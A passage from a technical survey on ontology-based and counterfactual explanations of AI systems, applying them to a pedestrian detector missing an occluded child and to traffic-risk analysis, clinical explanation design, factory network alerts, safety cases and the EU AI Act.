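The nearest counterfactual is s5, which gives the explanation "if the child had been a pedestrian, the detector would have found them". This sounds odd because a child is a pedestrian. The annotator labelled someone in s5 only as a pedestrian, and under the open-world assumption that person could also be a child. To state the intended contrast, the engineers would need a class Adult, disjoint from Child. If they place it under Pedestrian and relabel r5, s5 is still the nearest scene, with an edit distance of 2.

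Using existing scenes means nobody has to create an image, but two real scenes also differ in ways the ontology doesn't record, such as the light or the distance to the camera. Any of these differences could be the reason for the different result.

### Why the counterfactual and the learned description differ

The counterfactual for s1 points to the child, whereas the learned description of the misses points to vulnerable road users behind motor vehicles. Both can be correct because they explain different things. The counterfactual explains the difference between one miss and one success. Both s1 and s5 contain a pedestrian behind a van, so the van can't distinguish them. The learned description is meant to capture what all four misses have in common, and only two of them are known to contain a child.

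Other misses have different counterfactuals:

| Missed scene | Nearest found scene | Change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | s5 | Child → Pedestrian | 1 |
| s2 | s5 | none | 0 |
| s3 | s6 | remove the truck | 2 |
| s4 | s5 | Child → Pedestrian, Truck → Van | 3 |
| s4 | s7 | Truck → Hedge | 3 |

The explanation for s3 is about occlusion, and for s4 there is a tie. The method gives no explanation for s2 because the ontology describes s2 and s5 identically.

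Scene s2 also casts doubt on the counterfactual for s1. Changing the child in s1 to a pedestrian gives a description that fits both s2 and s5, but the detector missed the pedestrian in s2. The engineers can conclude at most that the detector sometimes finds a pedestrian behind a van.

Both explanations could still identify real causes. Suppose the detector needs to see a large enough area of a person's body. A van hides part of the body, and a child's body is smaller. In s1, either removing the van or replacing the child with a tall adult might then be enough for the detector to find the pedestrian. The missed pedestrian in s2 might be short or bending down.

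### What hierarchy distance leaves out

The number of edges between two classes depends on how the engineers built the hierarchy. If they add a class LargeObstacle directly above both Van and Hedge, the distance between Van and Hedge falls from three edges to two. If they also insert two age groups between Child and Pedestrian, the distance between Child and Pedestrian rises from one edge to three. Scene s7 is now nearer to s1 than s5 is, so the explanation changes from the child to the van, even though the detector is the same and the new axioms may all be true.

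The choice of measure matters too. *Explaining ELH Concept Descriptions through Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) explains an ontology's conclusions rather than a classifier's, and its measure counts the assertions someone would have to add or remove to change a conclusion. The table compares three measures.

| Replacement | Edges | 1 − Wu-Palmer similarity | Assertions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
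| Child → Pedestrian | 1 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Van → Truck | 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Child → Cyclist | 3 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Van → Hedge | 3 | 1.00 | 2 |

If the engineers counted assertions, s5 and s7 would be equally close to s1.

None of these measures accounts for how objects look in the camera image. A white van and a white garden wall may look almost the same to a detector, although a hierarchy would probably place them far apart. A child in a dark coat and a child in a reflective vest look very different, but their distance is 0 because they belong to the same class.

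They also do not measure causal influence. A small edit may have no effect on the output, and the edit that matters may be a large one. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) similarly criticizes methods that measure changes in pixels, most of which look for small differences without causal reasoning. Causal plausibility is especially important in medicine. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that if a diagnosis changes only after an implausible or excessive modification, the explanation may have no clinical use.

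Hierarchy distance is therefore better suited to choosing which changes to test first. It favours changes that people can describe in a few words, and the engineers can then check whether the detector responds to them.

### Relations between objects

Matching objects only by class can also leave out how they are related. For example, one scene might have a child behind a van and a car in plain view, while another has the car behind the van and the child in plain view. Both contain a child, a car and a van, so the distance between them is 0, although the child should be much easier to detect in the second scene.

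Dimitriou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024), in *Structure Your Data*, address this by comparing scene graphs, whose nodes are objects and whose edges are relations. The distance between two graphs is the total weight of the lowest-weight series of edits that turns one into the other. For the two scenes above, this means deleting one "behind" edge and adding another. Finding the lowest-weight series is very slow for large graphs, so Dimitriou and colleagues train a graph neural network to speed up the comparison.

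*U-CECE* (2026) lets the user choose between three levels of detail: single concepts, sets that record simple relations, and full graphs. Its experiments on bird photographs and everyday scenes examine the trade-off between detail and the amount of computation. The carmaker would need at least the second level, because it is asking about a spatial relation, who is behind what.

### Editing the image

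Researchers can now use an image generator to make a proposed change to a picture and then run the classifier again. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) does this with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that can also edit existing pictures. The program proposes edits step by step and, according to a summary of *V-CECE*, chooses them with WordNet, a hierarchy of English word meanings, and an optimal matching algorithm.

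In one example, a classifier has to decide whether a driver should stop or go. The program proposes removing a car, after which nothing in the scene requires the driver to stop. People changed their answer to "go", and so did a large model that handles both images and text. A convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, kept answering "stop" until several more edits had heavily altered the picture. The proposed edit was a sensible explanation of how a person would decide, but not of how this network did.

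*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) starts from explanations that vision-language models give for their own answers. The method edits the objects mentioned in an explanation and asks the model again. In a driving scene, for instance, it removes a pedestrian from a crossing and then replaces another pedestrian on the kerb with a fire hydrant. It checks that the changes stay within the object's outline. Not every edit is expected to change the answer.

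*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets users switch concepts on and off while the program generates an image. The model preserves correlations between features, which should make the images more realistic but could make it harder to find causes. If parked vans and dusk usually occur together in the training images, switching off the van might also brighten the sky.

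For s1, the engineers could edit two copies of the image, replacing the van with a hedge of the same size in one and the child with an adult in the other. If the detector finds the person in only one copy, they know which change matters in this scene. If it finds nobody in either, the cause may be something the ontology has no term for. They should also make a third copy that replaces the van with a different van, because editing may leave traces that affect the detector.

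## Use in automated driving, medicine and industrial security

The carmaker is invented, but researchers have applied similar methods to traffic recordings, existing pedestrian detectors, clinical software and a small industrial network. The table shows who would use the results and what the researchers tested the methods on.

| Application | Who reads the result | Decision it informs | Tested on |
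|---|---|---|---|
| finding dangerous situations in traffic | safety engineers | which scenarios to test and which risks to address | drone recordings, simulated traffic |
| checking pedestrian detectors against rules | developers | which images to inspect, or when to distrust an output | public photographs |
| choosing types of explanation for clinicians | designers of clinical software | which explanations to build | lists of questions, a prototype, interviews |
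| explaining alerts in a factory network | security analysts | which alerts to investigate first | a demonstration system with staged attacks |

None of these evaluations took place in routine operation.

### Dangerous situations in traffic recordings

Conventional measures of danger in traffic give little warning. Time to collision, for example, becomes small only when two vehicles are already about to crash. Westhofen and colleagues (2022) try to recognize earlier warning signs, such as a pedestrian behind parked cars. Their ontology consists of 26 OWL 2 files and follows a model that divides the traffic environment into six layers: the road network, roadside structures, temporary changes to these two, dynamic objects such as cars and pedestrians, environmental conditions, and digital information.

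OWL can't calculate whether a parked van blocks a driver's view, so a Python program does the geometry. It calculates the area behind each object that an observer cannot see, and records an occlusion if something else lies at least partly in that area. The reasoner then applies the axioms and rules. Its conclusions may require more calculations, so the two programs alternate until the Python program produces no new facts. The geometry is two-dimensional and treats any object with a height above zero as blocking the view, so the program can record a lorry as hidden behind a low wall.

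Westhofen and colleagues tested the system on 16 short drone recordings from the four intersections in Aachen, about three minutes in total, with 361 road users. At one scene per second, it found 114,922 warning signs, or 628 per scene. The paper converts this to 1.74 per road user per scene, but it divides by all 361 road users, who were never all present at once. Its breakdown by intersection gives totals of 17 to 50, of which hidden infrastructure, such as lane markings, accounts for 76% to 95%. No safety engineer could review 628 warning signs for every second of traffic, and the researchers themselves question whether their definitions are specific enough.

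They also examined whether blocked views coincide with dangerous encounters. Among 1,386 car-pedestrian pairs, eight had intersecting paths, and the view was blocked in seven of those. But it was also blocked in 61% of the other pairs. The correlation was only 0.04, and at that rate chance alone would produce seven or more blocked views in eight pairs about one time in eight. They compared occlusions with conventional danger measures in only one encounter, in which the time to collision between two vehicles fell to 0.6 seconds. The system had detected an occlusion between them beforehand.

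The 2022 paper notes that the reasoner, Pellet, needed a lot of time and memory, but gives no running times. Later work on temporal queries does report running times. The table compares the method that Westhofen and colleagues (2024) introduced with the rewriting method of Westhofen and colleagues (2025) on simulated 20-second recordings.

| Query | Crossing | 2024 method | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|
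| passing a parked vehicle | X | 351 s | 1.5 s |
| path intersects with a vulnerable road user's | T | 626 s | 17 s |
| turning right | X | 2,209 s | 1,500 s |
| changing lanes without signalling | X | 31,733 s | 7,207 s |

The first query was easy because the X-crossing had no parked vehicles. On the tests that both methods finished, the newer one was 19 times as fast on average, though the gain varied widely. It also completed three tests on which the older method had reached the ten-hour limit, but these took between 3.5 and 7.9 hours.

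Statements that contain "or" account for much of the computation. If an object is recorded as "a van or a truck", for example, a reasoner has to check both possibilities together. The 2025 paper defines a class of queries that never require this kind of check. A program can quickly determine whether a query belongs to this class, so engineers could check their queries before starting a long run.

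### Rules for a pedestrian detector

If a detector's activations indicate an arm but the detector reports no person, it has probably missed someone. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, turn this idea into an automatic check. They attach small networks to a detector's hidden layers. These networks are similar to the mapping networks described earlier but produce a value for every pixel. They introduce the rule as "heads and limbs belong to a person", but tested it with eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles, not whole heads.

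The check uses fuzzy logic, not OWL. If $a$ is the degree to which a pixel shows a body part and $b$ the degree to which the detector reports a person there, one version of the rule has the truth value

$$1 - a + ab$$

and the alarm is 1 minus this value, or $a(1 - b)$. A pixel with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$ gives an alarm of 0.72. To reduce the effect of isolated pixels, the program averages the alarm over windows of 33 by 33 pixels and uses the highest average in the image.

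An OWL axiom with the same content would not work as a check, because a reasoner would infer that an unnamed person exists rather than report an error. Schwalbe and colleagues instead evaluate the rule on the detector's output as it stands, as a SHACL validator would.

The experiments used two existing detectors, EfficientDet D1 and Mask R-CNN, and photographs from the public dataset MS COCO. One measure of success is the probability that an image with a missed person gets a higher alarm score than an image with no missed person, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The best versions of the check reached 0.70 for EfficientDet and 0.63 for Mask R-CNN, and ordinary true-or-false logic was only slightly worse.

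How useful this is depends on the alarm threshold. For EfficientDet, at least 95% of the alarms were correct at a high threshold, but they caught only about a tenth of the images with misses. A low threshold caught at least 98% of those images, with at least 60% of the alarms correct. Flagging every image would have done almost as well as the low threshold, because the paper's other scores imply that EfficientDet missed something in nearly 60% of all the images.

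The reverse rule, that every detected person should have a visible body part, is meant to catch false detections. These made up only 0.03% of EfficientDet's detections and 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's, and the best F1 score for catching them was 0.25.

The check may be most useful for choosing which images to inspect. The researchers inspected the images that broke the first rule most clearly and found that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered, while Mask R-CNN drew its boxes too small when an object divided a person into separate visible parts. The carmaker could turn both observations into test conditions. The check needs very little computation, so it might be fast enough for a moving car. However, it would miss a child if the small networks recognized none of the child's body parts.

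### Explanation types for clinicians

In medicine, Doctor XAI uses a hierarchy of diagnoses to explain individual predictions. *Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) instead uses OWL to describe explanations themselves. It is written for designers of clinical software who must decide which explanations to offer.

The ontology defines nine types of explanation, each linked to a question that users might ask. A case-based explanation, for example, answers "To what other situations has this recommendation been applied?" A contextual explanation answers a question about the broader circumstances behind a recommendation. Its definition, slightly simplified, is

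$$\text{ContextualExplanation} \equiv \exists\text{isBasedOn}.\text{SystemRecommendation} \sqcap \exists\text{isBasedOn}.(\text{ContextualKnowledge} \sqcap \exists\text{inRelationTo}.(\text{Situation} \sqcup \text{ObjectRecord}))$$

In a clinical system, the object record is the patient's record. Suppose a program recommends a diabetes drug, and its explanation cites both the recommendation and contextual knowledge about the patient's kidney function. If these links are encoded in the ontology's terms, a reasoner can classify the explanation as contextual.

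The definition covers what an explanation refers to, not whether it is correct, so an explanation that cited another patient's kidney test by mistake could still count as contextual. A missing link to a system recommendation may also go unnoticed, because a separate axiom states that every explanation is based on some system recommendation. The reasoner can therefore classify an explanation even if the designer forgot to record the recommendation.

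For their clinical case, Chari and colleagues drew on an earlier design study with a prototype for diabetes decision support. They refined the ontology by analysing which types of explanation clinicians used in a requirements-gathering session. They evaluated it with competency questions that a designer might ask, such as which explanation types suit particular users and a particular system. These questions test whether the ontology contains the information a designer needs, but not whether the resulting software helps clinicians make better decisions.

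The thesis *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (Chari, 2024) extends the earlier work with version 2.0 of the ontology, which adds six explanation types. The thesis applies this version to six cases, including drug recommendation, medical expenditure and credit approval.

The thesis also presents a dashboard that predicts the risk of chronic kidney disease and answers questions about the prediction using diabetes guidelines. Clinicians on an expert panel saw the dashboard and discussed it in interviews. Four themes emerged: the clinical value of the explanations, whether they suggest an action, their connection to the patient's data, and their connection to outside medical knowledge. Interviews like these can show what clinicians want from an explanation, but not how it would affect their treatment decisions.

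Another program in the thesis, MetaExplainer, uses the ontology more directly. It identifies which type of explanation a question calls for, runs a suitable explanation method and puts the result into words. The test questions came from a GPT language model, so it is unclear how well the program would handle real questions from clinicians.

### Alerts in a factory network

Traffic in a factory's computer network is fairly regular, because the same programs keep reading the same sensor values. Himmelhuber, Dold and colleagues (2022), in *Detection, Explanation and Filtering of Cyber Attacks Combining Symbolic and Sub-Symbolic Methods*, trained a graph neural network on normal traffic in a demonstration system with a conveyor belt, a camera and several servers. The network estimates how likely each new event is, and unlikely events trigger alerts. On its own, an alert might tell an analyst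 only that one address connected to another. The researchers add an explanation in four steps:

1. DL-Learner searches for class expressions that fit suspicious events and exclude normal ones.
2. A reasoner determines which expressions apply to each alert.
3. Another program, GNNExplainer, estimates which part of the graph influenced the network. The overlap between this part and the class expression is the explanation's fidelity. (This is not the same measure as a surrogate model's fidelity.)
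4. A program translates the expression into English.

In one staged attack, an application called App4 read a device's hardware revision, which is text, instead of the numbers it normally read. The learned expression describes an event whose client is App4 and whose variable has a data type other than "real", a numeric type. An analyst can see at once what was unusual. Under the open-world assumption, however, the reasoner can apply this expression only if the ontology rules out that the text type and "real" are the same type.

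The system produced 105 alerts, and Himmelhuber and colleagues tested what would happen if analysts saw only those with an explanation:

| Alerts shown | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 64 | 41 | 61% |
| with an explanation | 64 | 14 | 82% |
| with an explanation and fidelity above zero | 39 | 3 | 93% |

The first filter removed 66% of the false alarms and apparently no correct alerts, though it may have lost one about SSH (remote login) connections. The paper's breakdown by attack type lists 23 SSH alerts, 14 of them false, but only eight correct ones instead of nine. The stricter filter removed 93% of the false alarms but also 25 correct alerts, including 14 about network scans. Himmelhuber and colleagues therefore suggest using fidelity to rank alerts rather than hide them.

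Even the first filter could be dangerous in a real factory. DL-Learner derived the expressions from suspicious events that the network had flagged, and the paper describes no separate set of attacks for testing the filter. A new kind of attack might match none of the 16 learned expressions, and the filter would then hide the alert for it. A safer design would show unexplained alerts lower in the list rather than hide them.

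Some expressions are also very broad. One describes a network scan only as something that uses port 22, the usual port for SSH. It fits the staged scan, which tried that port on computers that normally use another, but it would also fit an administrator's ordinary login. The researchers expect explanations to save analysts time but report no test with analysts.

### What a safety argument can use

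A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. An ontology can contribute to one by defining failure conditions precisely. The claim "the detector has trouble with occlusion" is hard to test, but a program can apply the definition of HiddenRoadUserScene to every recording. Westhofen and colleagues (2022) point out that such definitions have to be the same throughout the safety case, including in the labelling of the test data.

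An ontology can also connect requirements to tests. Westhofen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a requirement that a vehicle should adapt its speed when "the absence of pedestrians is not guaranteed". Engineers can express this situation as a query, find every matching moment in a test drive, and check the vehicle's speed at those moments. Open-world reasoning suits this wording. If someone later changes an axiom, engineers can use justifications to see which matches depended on it.

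Coverage is harder to establish. Westhofen and colleagues (2022) propose three questions about a set of scenario classes:

- Can two of them occur together, such as a foggy night and sun glare?
- Is one a special case of another?
- Does every scenario belong to at least one of them?

A reasoner could answer the third by testing whether the ontology entails

$$\text{Scenario} \sqsubseteq S_1 \sqcup S_2 \sqcup \cdots \sqcup S_n$$

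Classes for left and right turns alone would fail this test if the ontology allows a vehicle to drive straight. The 2022 paper leaves these three questions for future work.

The carmaker can start by counting the combinations of road user and obstacle that its scenes cover. Its ontology has three labels for vulnerable road users (Child, Pedestrian and Cyclist) and three for the objects hiding them in the example (Van, Truck and Hedge). The eight scenes contain five of the nine possible combinations. No scene shows a cyclist behind a van, for instance, so that is an obvious one to add.

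Even if all nine cells were filled, they would contain no information about dusk or rain, because neither is in the vocabulary. Westhofen and colleagues try to fix this by extending the ontology whenever a traffic conflict occurs that none of the known factors explains. They argue that the list of factors will eventually be complete if there are finitely many and each leaves recognizable traces in the data. A falling number of unexplained conflicts would suggest progress, but it could also mean that the engineers had stopped collecting new kinds of recordings.

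### Standards and law

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that can arise in a vehicle even when nothing is broken, for example because its detector is poor at recognizing partly hidden children. Westhofen and colleagues (2022) cite a draft of the standard for its aim of reducing unknown hazardous scenarios, and their ontology is one way to pursue that aim. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals more specifically with the safety of AI in road vehicles, but neither document prescribes an ontology.

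The European Union's AI Act doesn't require one either, but three of its articles concern information that an ontology could help provide:

- Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output. The instructions must also describe known circumstances that could create risks, and a well-defined failure condition could go there.
- Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it.
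- Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. An ontology's justification would not be enough by itself, because it does not show what role a model played.

The Act leaves motor vehicles largely to separate vehicle-approval law, so Articles 13 and 14 don't directly apply to the carmaker's detector. Under the version adopted in 2024, they apply to medical AI that needs an outside assessment as a medical device. Article 86 covers a separate list of uses, which includes emergency triage of patients but not medical diagnosis in general.

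The original timetable set August 2, 2026, as the starting date for high-risk uses on that list and August 2, 2027, for regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so developers should check the text in force.

### Hazards in use

A reasoner can reach a wrong conclusion from correct axioms if the description of the scene is wrong. In the running example, people described the images, but in a moving car the facts would have to come from its own sensors, possibly through the same detector whose misses the engineers want to catch. In s1, the detector finds nobody, so the assertions about r1 would be missing and the ontology would not entail that s1 is a HiddenRoadUserScene. The definition can help explain the miss afterwards, but it can't provide a live warning. For that,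 the engineers would need a class for places where a van could be hiding someone, whether or not the detector finds anyone there.

Sensor errors also affect queries about time. If a tracker loses a cyclist in one of 200 snapshots, a query for cyclists who stay in the lane throughout may no longer return that cyclist. *Optimal Alignment of Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Fernández Gil et al., 2023) addresses such errors by computing the smallest change to the data that would make a query succeed. If restoring one fact is enough, an engineer has good reason to check the recording. But because the change is chosen to make the query succeed, the altered data are a hypothesis and not evidence that the situation occurred.

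Some situations fall outside the ontology's vocabulary. Westhofen and colleagues (2022) give the example of a person in a carnival costume whom a detector does not recognize. Under open-world reasoning, whether anyone is there remains unknown, but the car's control software could still treat a space not known to contain a person as empty.

Speed is another obstacle. The slowest query in the table for the 2025 method took about 360 times as long as the traffic it analysed. Even the fastest would not be ready for live use, because the method analyses finished recordings and a warning has to come before the events are over. Engineers could use an OWL reasoner during development to find and define dangerous situations, then build much simpler checks for the car. They would have to test those checks separately, since a simplified version may no longer match the original definition.

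People may still trust an explanation because it looks logical. "Network scan is something whose port is 22" reads like a definition, although a program learned it from a few staged attacks. A fidelity above zero isn't enough to justify that trust, since it requires only some overlap with the part of the graph that seemed to influence the network. In the audit described at the beginning, Shapley explanations raised analysts' confidence without improving their performance, and the same could happen here. Researchers could test this by giving analysts a mixture of correct and false alerts, with and without explanations, and counting how many false alerts they accept in each case.
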